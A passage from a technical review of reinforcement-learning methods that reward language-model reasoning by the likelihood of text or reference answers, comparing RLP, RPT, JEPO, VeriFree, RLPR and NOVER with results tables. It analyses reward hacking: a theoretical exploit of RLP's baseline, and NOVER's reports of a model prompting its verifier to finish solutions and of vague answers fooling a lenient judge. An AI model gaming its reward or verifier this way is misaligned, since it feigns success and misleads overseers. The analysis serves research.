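r(z) = [log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x)] + [log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

The first bracket is the information gain in the strict sense, since it compares the same model with and without a thought. The second is how much the model without a thought has improved on its lagging copy. Either could make the average reward positive.

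### The lagging copy and the exploit it should prevent

If the reward were only the first bracket, a model could raise it by becoming worse at predicting without a thought, because that lowers the term being subtracted. Suppose a thought brings a token's probability to 0.80, and the model's no-thought probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The first bracket rises from 2.08 to 2.77 nats, although the thought is no more useful than before. The actual reward stays at 2.08 if the copy still gives the token 0.10.

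Hatamizadeh and colleagues introduced the lag partly to mitigate reward hacking. They rejected a frozen copy because the model would move too far from it during training. They also rejected a copy with no lag, arguing that the reward would collapse towards zero and invite degenerate strategies. This second argument is doubtful, because only the second bracket would vanish without a lag.

They add that the exploit does not occur in practice, because the copy can get worse only after the model does, and a worse model immediately loses reward through log p. But log p measures prediction with the thought in place, so a model could get worse at predicting without thoughts while staying just as good with them. The copy would eventually get worse in the same way, and the reported gain would rise.

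Step 4 closes the exploit. The copy's score b is the same for all 16 thoughts, so it cancels when the program subtracts the mean. A model that ruins its no-thought predictions raises the reward of every thought in the group equally, so none of them gains an advantage. For the same reason, the copy has no influence on training. RLP as published therefore trains with the log-probability reward and a group mean, and the copy only supplies a figure to report.

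Nothing in the appendix changes this. Hatamizadeh and colleagues mention normalising within the group and clipping the advantages, but neither restores b once the program has subtracted the mean. They also argue that the copy prevents reward inflation because sustained positive advantages arise only when the model beats the no-thought prediction. But some thoughts in a group can receive positive advantages even when every thought makes the prediction worse.

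They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with the copy's decay rate set to 0.99, 0.995, 0.999 and 0.9995. The overall averages were 38.82, 39.21, 39.54 and 39.20, respectively, which they interpret as a bell-shaped curve peaking at 0.999. By their equations, the decay rate cannot affect the weights, so the four runs should differ only by chance. Either the 0.7-point spread is noise, or the training program did something that the published algorithm leaves out.

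The code could settle the question. Hatamizadeh and colleagues linked to a repository when they announced the paper on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, but a reader replied that the repository contained only a licence and a PDF. The repository's page describes the project but lists no releases.

### Results before and after post-training

In the main experiment, Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B on 1 billion tokens of academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web pages. They then post-trained each model in the same way, with SFT on worked reasoning followed by RLVR on 7,500 mathematics problems. They repeated this with Nemotron-Nano-12B, a larger NVIDIA model with a different architecture, starting from a checkpoint trained on 19.8 trillion tokens and applying RLP on 250 million more. The comparison model continued ordinary pretraining to 20 trillion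 tokens, so it received 800 times as much additional text.

The scores are averages over tests in mathematics and science, in percent.

| Model and stage | Without RLP | With RLP | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, before post-training | 30.32 | 36.03 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after post-training | 39.34 | 42.51 | 3.17 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B, before post-training | 42.81 | 61.32 | 18.51 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B, after post-training | 65.31 | 68.09 | 2.78 |

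In the table, RLP's lead in overall score shrinks after post-training, by almost half for Qwen and by 85 percent for Nemotron. The relative lead also shrinks, from 19 to 8 percent for Qwen and from 43 to 4 percent for Nemotron. These overall scores contradict the claim by Hatamizadeh and colleagues that the gains compound with post-training. Still, some of the lead remains after a post-training stage that itself teaches reasoning, which might not be true of many improvements to a base model.

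A second comparison model for Qwen continued ordinary pretraining on the same 1 billion tokens. It scored 30.85 before post-training and 39.90 after. The table's mathematics averages mistakenly divide the sum of five scores by six. Dividing by five gives 36.9 for continued pretraining and 38.1 for RLP, a difference of only 1.2 points. Most of RLP's lead over this model comes from science, which the overall score counts twice, once for each of two ways of sampling answers. The lead is partly due to harm from continued pretraining, which lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 50.08 to 41.95, while RLP raised it to 56.14.

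After post-training, the RLP model falls behind the comparison model on one of Nemotron's science averages. Averaged over four sampled answers, the comparison model scores 66.86 and the RLP model 64.83. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the RLP model leads 64.52 to 58.91. The comparison model's scores also differ strangely between the two procedures, so neither average is safe to rely on alone. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it scores 61.78 with greedy decoding and 73.21 with sampling.

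### What RLP teaches a model

Much of the early gain may come from learning to give answers in a form the grading program can read. Before post-training, the comparison Nemotron scored 25.25 percent on GPQA, graduate-level science questions with four options each, where guessing would give 25. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also tried RLP on a much earlier Nemotron checkpoint, trained on 4 trillion tokens. It scored 11.59 percent on MMLU, less than half of what guessing would give, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. After 1 billion tokens of RLP, its score on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, rose from 29.56 to 81.42. Post-training teaches every model the expected form of an answer, which would help explain why the leads narrow so much.

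RLP is also unlikely to teach much new knowledge, because so few tokens earned a reward. Hatamizadeh and colleagues call the reward dense because it is available at every position in a document, but in their experiments they scored one random token per document, since writing long thoughts at every position would take too much compute. Their shorter runs had 200 steps of 512 documents, so they scored 102,400 of 170 million tokens, or 0.06 percent.

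The choice of documents made little difference. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen on six collections, ranging from competition mathematics to web pages, and the average scores were all between 41.4 and 43.4. The choice should matter much more if the model were mainly learning from the documents' content. They also compared training only on mathematics with training only on science, and concluded that each improves its own subject more. Their figures don't support this for mathematics, where the model trained on science scored 49.17 and the model trained on mathematics scored 48.23.

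*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical account of how reinforcement learning can bring out an existing ability. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small models to multiply 50 numbers, each either +1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples listed the intermediate products, and the rest gave only the result. The models learned to write out the steps about a quarter of the time, and were correct when they did. Otherwise they guessed. With greedy decoding, they always gave only the result and did no better than chance. Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to 100 percent after a handful of sequences. Answers that included the steps were right more often, so they earned more reward, and the models wrote more of them. The reward was for correct results, not information gain, so the analysis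 is an analogy for RLP and not a test of it.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a related pattern in larger experiments that apply reinforcement learning to early pretraining checkpoints. Checkpoints that solved more test problems in k attempts before reinforcement learning also solved more in k attempts afterward. A similar dependence would be unsurprising in RLP, because it can only reinforce useful thoughts that the model already writes occasionally.

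The thoughts are often modest. Hatamizadeh and colleagues read 50 random examples and found them grammatical and relevant to their contexts. In the one they print, a news item about a school ornament competition breaks off after "The four winning classes will". The model predicts that a specific detail will follow, such as what the classes receive, and recommends keeping the neutral tone. The prediction is sensible, but an ordinary news item gives a model little to reason about.

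### A control with matched compute

Writing 16 long thoughts for each scored token is expensive, so a comparison on equal amounts of text favours RLP. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore estimated the total work as

(thoughts per document × sequence length × documents per step × steps) + input tokens

For a run on 170 million tokens, this came to about 6 billion tokens. Ordinary pretraining therefore got 6 billion tokens from the same collection, Nemotron-CrossThink, which contains questions and answers in several subjects. The science column shows scores from greedy decoding, but the overall average also includes the sampled science scores.

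| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Text used | Mathematics | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 35.96 | 34.50 | 34.19 |
| Continued pretraining | 170 million | 37.11 | 35.76 | 35.01 |
| Continued pretraining | 6 billion | 43.90 | 37.74 | 38.04 |
| RLP | 170 million | 49.76 | 42.54 | 43.36 |

(The untrained model scores higher here than the 30.32 in the earlier table because this mathematics average omits AIME25, a very hard competition, and divides correctly.)

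RLP leads by 5.32 points with matched compute. The compute estimate favors ordinary pretraining in one respect, because generating a token takes only about a third of the computation needed to train on one. In their appendix, Hatamizadeh and colleagues also give the 6-billion-token model a score of 35.60 and RLP a lead of 7.76, but their table lists 35.60 as the score of a different run, on 1 billion tokens of general text.

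This is the best evidence for RLP, though the competing method, continued pretraining, may not have been run with the best settings. It used batches of 6 million tokens, so the run on 170 million tokens had only about 28 steps, at a low learning rate of at most one millionth. The 6-billion-token run had about 1,000 steps at the same settings. Another useful control would be to run the same reinforcement learning with random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to test what a model can already do.

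### Thought length and the KL penalty

The limit on thought length had a much larger effect than any other setting. These are the overall averages for Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 34.03 before training.

| Maximum tokens per thought | Average after RLP |
|---|---|
| 64 | 11.50 |
| 128 | 9.96 |
| 256 | 14.08 |
| 512 | 24.65 |
| 1,024 | 38.89 |
| 2,048 | 42.17 |
| 4,096 | 42.21 |

Training with limits of 512 tokens or fewer made the model considerably worse. At 64 tokens, its GSM8K score fell from 54.16 to 2.84. Hatamizadeh and colleagues attribute the pattern to the capacity available for thinking. A plausible explanation for the drop is that the model learned to finish within the limit and then wrote too little reasoning on the tests. Quiet-STaR had improved scores with 16-token thoughts, but it was tested on immediate answers, so there was no written reasoning to shorten.

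Hatamizadeh and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which, like the penalty in LaTRO, discourages the model from drifting from its original way of writing. Two small penalties gave averages of 41.35 and 41.44, compared with 42.17 without one. They left the penalty out, which also saved memory and time. The difference may be noise, since it is about as large as the spread among the four decay rates, which should have had no effect. The differences between numbers of thoughts per position may also be noise, as averages ranged from 41.38 with four thoughts to 42.17 with 16.

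### Reinforcement Pre-Training

A few months before RLP, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced a simpler method in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, or RPT. It is essentially RLVR with the document's own text as the correct answer. The model writes a thought and then predicts the next words. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. If a text about electric force continues with "size and decreases", both "size" and "size and" get a reward of 1, while "magnitude" gets 0.

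Many tokens in text are either obvious or nearly impossible to guess. With an all-or-nothing reward, all the thoughts in a group for such a token tend to get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. Dong and colleagues therefore used a smaller model to find positions where the next token is uncertain and trained only on those. They drew the text from 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, and started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

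On the easiest of the three test groups, the starting model predicted 41.60 percent of tokens correctly without reasoning, but only 3.31 percent when it reasoned first. RPT raised accuracy with reasoning to 45.11 percent. Most of that increase recovered the accuracy that reasoning had lost, and the improvement over predicting without reasoning was 3.5 points. RPT also raised accuracy on 200 ordinary test problems from 51.2 to 56.3 percent. After further RLVR, the RPT model reached 58.3 percent and the original model 52.7, so the lead did not narrow in this small test.

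Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RLP with RPT on Qwen3-1.7B. When both methods used the same training text, RLP averaged 43.35 and RPT 41.69, although RPT received rewards at many more positions. When they also matched the number of scored tokens, and so roughly the compute, RLP averaged 42.86 and RPT 35.68. They report the second difference as 20 percent in the main text and 16 percent in the appendix, and the mathematics and science averages they print imply about 19 percent.

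The second result suggests that RPT depends on many scored tokens, which is expected when the reward is often the same for a whole group. The useful difference between the two rewards is that RLP's is graded, while RPT's, like STaR's, is all or nothing. The result is not evidence that the no-thought baseline helps, because that baseline cancels in RLP's update.

### Later work and a stronger baseline

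One objection to both methods is that ordinary text has many acceptable continuations. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) argues that next-token prediction therefore provides only a pseudo-reward, whereas a mathematics problem has a definite answer. The objection applies more strongly to RPT, which gives no reward for a good synonym. RLP uses log-probability, which is highest on average when the model's predictions match the actual spread of continuations, so over many documents it does not penalise reasonable uncertainty. In any single update, however, RLP scores all 16 thoughts against the one word the writer happened to choose.

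Some later systems score longer stretches of text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) introduces RLPT, which rewards a model for correctly predicting the next segment of a document. Its 2026 conference version reports that RLPT yields gains of 4.6 percent in continued pretraining of Qwen3-8B and 3.4 percent when used as a starting point for post-training. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies the approach to looped language models, which repeat internal computations instead of writing out their reasoning.

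In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) moved further away from matching the original text. They have a model generate the next 128 tokens of a document and use a stronger model to judge the result. They argue that matching the document is sometimes undesirable, because the original may be unsafe, false or badly written. They report relative improvements over standard pretraining of 36.2 percent in factuality and 18.5 percent in safety. Their method no longer penalizes synonyms or rewards matching a bad original, but it again requires judgements of which response is better, which information-gain rewards avoid.

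The most serious challenge to reinforcement learning on raw text comes from Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*. They collected 421,000 short mathematics solutions without written-out reasoning and 152,000 long reasoning examples that another model had generated. Earlier studies had compared reinforcement learning only with SFT on plain text. That kind of SFT can make a reasoning model stop writing out its reasoning, which probably explains why the plain-text baseline in Dong and colleagues' experiment fell from 51.2 to 10.7 percent. Tang, Fang and colleagues added a comparison with SFT on a mixture of both kinds of data.

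Every version started from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and finished with the same RLVR. Before that, the second and third versions went through SFT on the long examples, then reinforcement learning with the short solutions. The scores are averages over six competition mathematics tests.

| Training before RLVR | Score before RLVR | Score after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on long reasoning only | 48.9 | 59.0 |
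| The same, then RPT | 50.8 | 64.2 |
| The same, then RLPT | 51.2 | 63.6 |
| SFT on both kinds of data, mixed | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Reinforcement learning on the short solutions raised the final scores by about five points. Mixed SFT helped more and used less than a sixtieth of the computing time. It also had by far the lowest score before RLVR and the highest after it. Tang, Fang and colleagues attribute the low first score to a conflict between the two formats, which RLVR then resolves. Scores before post-training may therefore be a poor guide to scores after it, which matters for RLP because its largest gains also appear before post-training.

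They then examined what the model had learned from RPT, using 2,048 tokens that RPT's filter classed as uncertain. Accuracy with a thought rose from 29 to 55 percent during training, but the model could already predict about 48 percent of these tokens without one. The thoughts also became shorter and settled into a few templates that completed the immediate phrase. When the researchers changed the training to keep the thoughts long and varied, the final scores were slightly lower. Adding RPT or RLPT after mixed SFT did not help either. On the 2024 AIME competition, for example, the final score was 87.50 without the extra stage, 86.35 with RPT and 87.21 with RLPT.

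Tang, Fang and colleagues did not test RLP's reward. Their mixed SFT also depends on 152,000 reasoning examples from a strong model, and RLP does not need such examples. Still, a graded reward would not by itself prevent the collapse into templates, because a thought that only completes the immediate phrase also raises the probability of the next token. RLP's published comparisons include continued pretraining on reasoning-rich data, but no model trained on a mixture of plain text and long reasoning before RLVR.

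## Question-and-answer data: JEPO, VeriFree, RLPR, NOVER and DRER

RLP scores each thought by how much it helps predict a single word of a document, but many words give a model nothing to reason about. Answers to questions are better targets because they usually depend on some reasoning. In 2025, several groups applied likelihood rewards to question-and-answer data, hoping to extend RLVR's success in mathematics and programming to subjects such as law, chemistry and business.

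### Answers that a program cannot check

Many questions in those subjects have a reference answer, but no program can reliably recognise a correct answer that is worded differently. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, measured the problem on WebInstruct, a collection of web questions. They sampled eight responses per question, had human annotators mark each one, and kept 50 WebInstruct questions and 50 mathematics questions that had both correct and incorrect responses. They then calculated how reliably each scoring method ranked correct responses above incorrect ones. A perfect method scores 1 and a random one 0.5. A rule-based program scored 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on WebInstruct, mainly because it rejected correct answers. A small language model that other researchers had trained as a verifier scored 0.92 on mathematics and 0.69 on WebInstruct.

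A model can also learn to exploit its verifier. *NOVER* (2025) describes a model that wrote only the first steps of a solution and prompted the verifier to finish the calculation. The verifier solved the problem itself and gave an undeserved reward. In another run, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as a lenient judge, Qwen2.5-7B learned to offer rough ideas instead of precise answers, and its accuracy fell from 20.7 to 3.8 percent.

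Four of the methods below replace the verifier with the probability of the reference answer. DRER keeps a correctness reward and adds to it.

| Method | Score of a thought | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| JEPO | Log-probability of the reference answer | Other thoughts |
| VeriFree | Probability of the whole reference answer | Other thoughts |
| RLPR | Mean probability of the answer's tokens, minus the same mean without a thought | No thought, then other thoughts |
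| NOVER | Rank by the perplexity of the reference answer | Other thoughts |
| DRER | Correctness, plus a bonus for improving on no thought | No thought |

### How answer length changes the score

The choice between probability, mean token probability and log-probability matters little for a short answer but a lot for a long one. In a hypothetical example, one reference answer has 3 tokens and another has 50. After one thought, the model gives every token a probability of 0.90. After another, it predicts a different word at one point and gives the reference token there only 0.01.

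| Reference answer | Token probabilities | Whole-answer probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | All 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | −0.32 |
| 3 tokens | One at 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.60 | −4.82 |
| 50 tokens | All 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.90 | −5.27 |
| 50 tokens | One at 0.01 | 0.00006 | 0.88 | −9.77 |

The unexpected token lowers the log-probability of both answers by 4.50 nats. It lowers the whole-answer probability by 0.72 for the short answer but by only 0.005 for the long one. A model trained on whole-answer probability therefore learns almost nothing from long answers, unless the method rescales the rewards within each group. The mean token probability drops by 0.30 for the short answer and 0.018 for the long one, because each token in the long answer makes up only a fiftieth of the score.

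A small drop is sensible if the model merely gave more probability to a synonym. But if the token is "not" in a legal answer, the mean token probability falls only slightly even though the error reverses the meaning.

### JEPO: one term for the thought and one for the answer

JEPO, the algorithm that Tang and colleagues built on the latent-variable bound, stands for Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization. Its simplest version maximises the average log-probability of the reference answer over all the thoughts the model might write:

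L = Σ π(z | x) log p(y | x, z)

Here π(z | x) is the probability that the model writes thought z, and the sum runs over all possible thoughts. Both factors depend on the model's weights, so the product rule of calculus gives two terms:

∇L = Σ ∇π(z | x) log p(y | x, z) + Σ π(z | x) ∇log p(y | x, z)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to increase a quantity fastest. No program can sum over every possible thought, but it can sample a few. Since ∇π equals π ∇log π, both sums become averages over sampled thoughts:

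∇L = E[log p(y | x, z) ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log p(y | x, z)]

These are the policy-gradient term, which trains the thought, and the SFT term, which trains the answer. RLVR also has a term for the answer, but it uses an answer the model sampled itself, which may be worded differently from the reference.

The full version of JEPO uses the tighter bound, the logarithm of the average probability over a group of thoughts. The advantage of thought i becomes

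Aᵢ = log(mean probability over the whole group) − log(mean probability over the other thoughts)

This is how much the thought raises the group's score. In the multiplication example, the advantages are 0.20 for the derivation, 0.36 for the bare statement and −0.39 for the misleading thought. The simplest version gives 1.76, 2.02 and −3.77 in the same order, so the misleading thought carries relatively less weight in the group version. A no-thought baseline would again cancel, because it would shift both logarithms by the same amount.

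The second term also changes, because the gradient of the logarithm of an average is a sum of the gradients for the individual thoughts, each weighted by that thought's share of the total probability. In the example the weights are 45, 54 and 1 percent, so the group version trains the answer almost entirely after thoughts that already make it likely.

Tang and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama 3.1 models, with four thoughts per question. They began with MATH, a set of competition-style problems with short answers that SymPy, a symbolic algebra program, can verify. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well on the test problems with JEPO as with RLVR, although RLVR did better on the training problems. The 70-billion-parameter model reached about 70 percent with JEPO, slightly more than with RLVR for a similar amount of compute.

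The next dataset, Numina, had about 22,000 problems after processing. SymPy could not check at least 40 percent of them, such as those whose answer is an inequality that holds for every real number. When SymPy alone judged the answers, the 70-billion-parameter model improved more slowly with JEPO than with RLVR. When a language model also reviewed the answers that SymPy had rejected, JEPO did slightly better than RLVR, especially on the problems SymPy could not check.

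The last experiment used 58,088 mathematical proofs, for which no verifier existed. After the same number of passes over the data, JEPO predicted held-out proofs better than SFT did. This is weaker evidence than a test score, because JEPO directly optimises the likelihood of reference proofs, and nobody graded the model's own proofs.

The answer term accounted for much of the improvement on proofs. When Tang and colleagues removed it, the model's predictions plateaued at a worse level. But on MATH, the best weight for this term was between 0 and 0.01, and they suspect that larger weights made the model memorise answers. They suggest that the model works out the answer to a short problem in its thought but only outlines a proof there, so it still has to learn to write the proof.

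### VeriFree: the exact-match reward without the sampling

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, start from RLVR itself. Suppose the model writes a thought and then samples an answer. It receives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference word for word, and 0 otherwise. For a given thought, the expected reward is

1 × p(y | x, z) + 0 × (1 − p(y | x, z)) = p(y | x, z)

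The program can therefore skip sampling an answer and use the probability of the reference answer as the reward. This leaves the expected update unchanged and removes a source of noise. After the derivation in the multiplication example, exact matching gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.80 and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree always gives 0.80.

If the three thoughts are equally likely, the exact-match reward has a variance of 0.242. Of this, 0.166 comes from differences between the thoughts and 0.076 from randomly sampling an answer. VeriFree removes the sampling variance. Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of its gradient is also never higher than with exact matching. Tang and colleagues prove a similar result for updates that subtract the mean reward of the other thoughts, as VeriFree does in practice.

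Before that subtraction, the gradient is

E[p(y | x, z) ∇log π(z | x) + p(y | x, z) ∇log p(y | x, z)]

VeriFree's gradient has the same two terms as JEPO's, but the probability of the correct answer now multiplies the answer term as well. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a thought that ends in a total of 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. The simplest version of JEPO would still train the model to answer 6 after this thought, which teaches it to ignore its reasoning. VeriFree would barely train the model to give that answer, because 6 is improbable after such a thought.

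The objection applies less to JEPO's group version, which gives the flawed thought little weight if the group contains better ones. But JEPO's weights still add up to 1 even if all the thoughts are bad. VeriFree's caution also has a drawback, because the model learns very little from questions it can almost never answer.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes on about 61,000 WebInstruct questions, with eight thoughts per question. For comparison, they also trained the same models using rewards from a verifier model. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are multiple-choice tests covering many subjects, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

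| Model and test | Before training | With verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8B, MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 1.7B, SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4B, SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8B, SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree roughly matched the verifier without needing a second model in memory. But Zhou and colleagues trained only on questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens, and these two tests are multiple-choice. The results therefore support using VeriFree across many subjects, but not for long answers, where the probability of the whole answer becomes tiny.

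The method also depends on where the program cuts the model's response to insert the reference answer. The model writes its answer after an opening tag, and the tag's last character can merge with the following text into a single token. If the program cuts after that character, it may score a sequence of tokens that the model would not have produced. Zhou and colleagues cut just before that character, and found that training became unstable when they cut after it.

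### RLPR: a baseline that does not cancel

RLPR uses the mean token probability. Let m(z) be the mean probability of the reference answer's tokens after thought z, and m₀ the same mean without a thought. The reward is

r(z) = m(z) − m₀ if this is positive, and 0 otherwise

RLPR clips negative differences to zero before it compares the thoughts in a group, so the no-thought baseline does not cancel.

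In the multiplication example, suppose the three digits are equally likely after each thought. The mean token probabilities are then 0.928 for the derivation, 0.983 for the bare statement and 0.271 for the misleading thought. Without a thought, the digits had probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so the baseline is 0.467 and the rewards after clipping are about 0.46, 0.52 and 0. Now suppose the model had already given 408 a probability of 0.97 without a thought. All three thoughts would make the answer less likely, so clipping would set all three rewards to zero and the group would have no effect on the model. Clipping gives a slightly harmful thought the same reward as a very harmful one, whereas RLP's update would still have reinforced the less harmful thoughts.

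Yu and colleagues tested the reward without subtracting the baseline or clipping. Accuracy fell from 55.4 to 52.7 percent on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics questions, and from 56.5 to 54.1 percent on Minerva, a mathematics test. The drop on TheoremQA amounts to about 20 of the 747 questions left after they removed those with images. They attribute the benefit to the subtraction, which they say removes the influence of the question and the reference answer. But when rewards are compared within a group, subtraction has no effect without clipping, so the benefit must come from the clipping or from chance.

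RLPR also skips questions on which the eight sampled responses get nearly the same reward. The threshold follows the average spread of rewards during training. Without this filter, accuracy fell by 2.9 points on TheoremQA and 1.4 on Minerva. The filter probably removes questions with long answers more often than those with short ones, because a single token has little effect on a long answer's score.

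Unlike JEPO and VeriFree, RLPR has no term that trains the model to produce the reference answer. Its policy-gradient update covers both the sampled thought and the sampled answer, but the reward depends only on the thought, because RLPR replaces the sampled answer with the reference answer before computing the reward. A thought gets the same reward whichever answer follows it, so the updates to the different answers cancel on average.

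Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 77,000 non-mathematical WebInstruct questions. The middle column averages four general reasoning tests, and the last column adds three mathematics tests.

| Training | General reasoning | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| RLVR with a rule-based program | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| General Reasoner, with a verifier model | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| VeriFree | 52.6 | 49.4 |
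| RLPR | 56.1 | 53.6 |

RLPR's reported 24.9 percent improvement in general reasoning is relative, and corresponds to 11.2 points. Its lead over the rule-based program is one point across all seven tests, which is surprisingly small if the program is as unreliable on WebInstruct as the comparison with human annotators suggests. The lead was larger on Llama 3.1 8B, where RLPR scored 42.3 percent and RLVR scored 38.5, and smaller on Gemma 2 2B, where RLPR scored 26.0 and RLVR scored 25.3.

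Yu and colleagues got the VeriFree score by running its published code themselves. In their table, VeriFree scores 2.6 points below the verifier-based General Reasoner, whereas Zhou and colleagues found VeriFree about equal to a verifier on Qwen3 models. Such conflicts are hard to resolve from the methods' own papers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues later compared several likelihood rewards under the same conditions.

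Replacing the mean token probability with the likelihood of the whole answer had a far greater effect than removing the baseline. Accuracy fell to 33.5 percent on TheoremQA and 34.2 percent on Minerva, below the untrained model's 41.4 and 37.6 percent. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of single improbable tokens, which are more likely to occur in long answers. VeriFree avoids this problem by leaving long answers out of its training data, so the result comes from testing whole-answer likelihood on longer answers than Zhou and colleagues designed the method for.

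Yu and colleagues also tested the mean token probability against human annotators' judgments. It ranked correct responses above incorrect ones more reliably than the verifier model, by at least 2 percent on mathematics and 20 percent on WebInstruct. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters gave better scores than the verifier. This supports the mean as a measure of quality before training, but does not show how reliable it remains once a model has learned to maximise it.

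### NOVER: ranking thoughts by perplexity

NOVER, short for No-Verifier Reinforcement Learning, starts from the perplexity of the reference answer and adjusts it for the length of the thought:

P(z) = exp(−log p(y | x, z) / (|y| × N)), with N = 1 + log |z|

Here |y| and |z| are the numbers of tokens in the answer and the thought. A copy of the model computes the score, and every 100 steps its weights move towards those of the current model. The program ranks each question's thoughts from lowest to highest perplexity. For open-ended tasks, eight thoughts receive rewards of 1, 7/8, 6/8 and so on down to 1/8. Where an answer is objectively right or wrong, only the best thought gets a reward.

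Ranking makes the no-thought baseline irrelevant, since subtracting the same number from every score leaves the order unchanged. The NOVER paper considers a reward based on the relative gain over no thought, but drops it because comparing thoughts within a group already does much the same. Ranking also prevents questions with large differences in perplexity from dominating training. However, a thought that is best by a tiny margin gets the same reward as one that is best by a wide margin, so noise can determine the update.

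The adjustment for length favours long thoughts. With natural logarithms, a 10-token thought that leaves an average loss of 0.5 nats per answer token has an adjusted perplexity of 1.16. A 100-token thought that leaves a loss of 0.8 nats predicts the answer less well but ranks higher, because its adjusted perplexity is 1.15. A separate efficiency reward counteracts this. It equals the share of the other thoughts that are both longer and higher in perplexity than the one being scored.

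Without the efficiency reward and the updates to the scoring copy, some training runs produced long, garbled text. In others, the thought shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the subject of the question. The NOVER paper attributes both failures to a mismatch between the scoring copy and the changing model, though the length adjustment may also have encouraged the long outputs. With all components included and no reward for badly formatted responses, the paper reports stable training for more than 200,000 steps.

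The NOVER paper tests the method on seven datasets covering general reasoning, social situations, story writing and translation, using only 2,000 training examples for the largest datasets. On average, Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.1 percent before training, 34.6 when prompted to reason, 38.9 after SFT on the reference answers and 47.3 after NOVER. Qwen2.5-3B went from 28.2 percent to 30.5 with SFT and 39.4 with NOVER. Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the open-ended answers, so the scores partly depend on another model's judgement.

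SFT did better than NOVER on FANToM, a dataset of conversations in which some questions have a false premise. For example, a question might ask what a character thinks of a film that the others discussed while she was out of the room, and the reference answer says that she is unaware of the discussion. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 29.7 percent after SFT and 23.4 percent after NOVER. NOVER's developers explain that the model rarely produces such an answer itself, so reinforcement learning has little to strengthen. JEPO's answer term would train the model on the reference wording directly, so JEPO might do better on FANToM.

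### Other right answers

Scoring against one wording of the reference answer can even rank a worse thought above a better one. Suppose the reference is "8/5". After the first thought, the model gives "8/5" a probability of 0.15 and the equally correct "1.6" a probability of 0.80. After the second, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10. The first thought leads to a correct answer 95 percent of the time and the second only 50 percent, but VeriFree would give the second a higher reward. All the scores in this section share this weakness, although the mean token probability reduces it when two long answers differ in only a few words.

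Tang and colleagues observed a related effect on Numina. RLVR raised accuracy on the test problems but did not raise the likelihood of their reference answers, whereas JEPO did. The researchers suggest that RLVR increased the combined probability of all the answer forms that SymPy accepts, without favouring the one in the dataset.

Zhou and colleagues tried to measure how much relying on one wording harms training. They had a stronger model answer the questions in a mathematics dataset, kept the answers that a program identified as equivalent to the reference, and added them to the training data. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the extended data did only slightly better than one trained on the original. The harm is therefore small for mathematics, where most alternatives are different notations for the same value. It could be much larger for an open question, which may have several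 correct answers with different content. DARL, a method from January 2026, is designed to address this problem.

Another way to limit the problem is to combine a likelihood reward with a verifier when one exists for some of the data. Tang and colleagues did this on Numina, using RLVR when at least one of four sampled answers passed SymPy's check and JEPO when none did. The combined method improved about as fast as RLVR on the SymPy score, and it matched JEPO when a language model reviewed the answers SymPy rejected. GeneralThinker, from May 2026, also combines a verifier with a likelihood reward.

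Yu and colleagues instead added the two kinds of advantage together on mathematics problems. Compared with the rule-based reward alone, accuracy rose from 44.8 to 48.8 percent on TheoremQA but fell from 50.0 to 49.0 percent on Minerva. They argue that a graded score can distinguish between two wrong answers, because 199 is generally better than 1 when the correct answer is 200. That is true of some arithmetic mistakes, but a numerically close answer can also come from entirely wrong reasoning.

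DRER adds the with-and-without comparison as a bonus to a correctness reward. The bonus can provide a training signal even when all the answers in a group are correct. The correctness reward also keeps the score high for a right answer in unusual wording, if the verifier accepts it and the bonus is small. But the comparison does not identify sound reasoning, as the bare statement in the multiplication example shows.

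## Meta's comparison of likelihood rewards and the shrinking chain of thought

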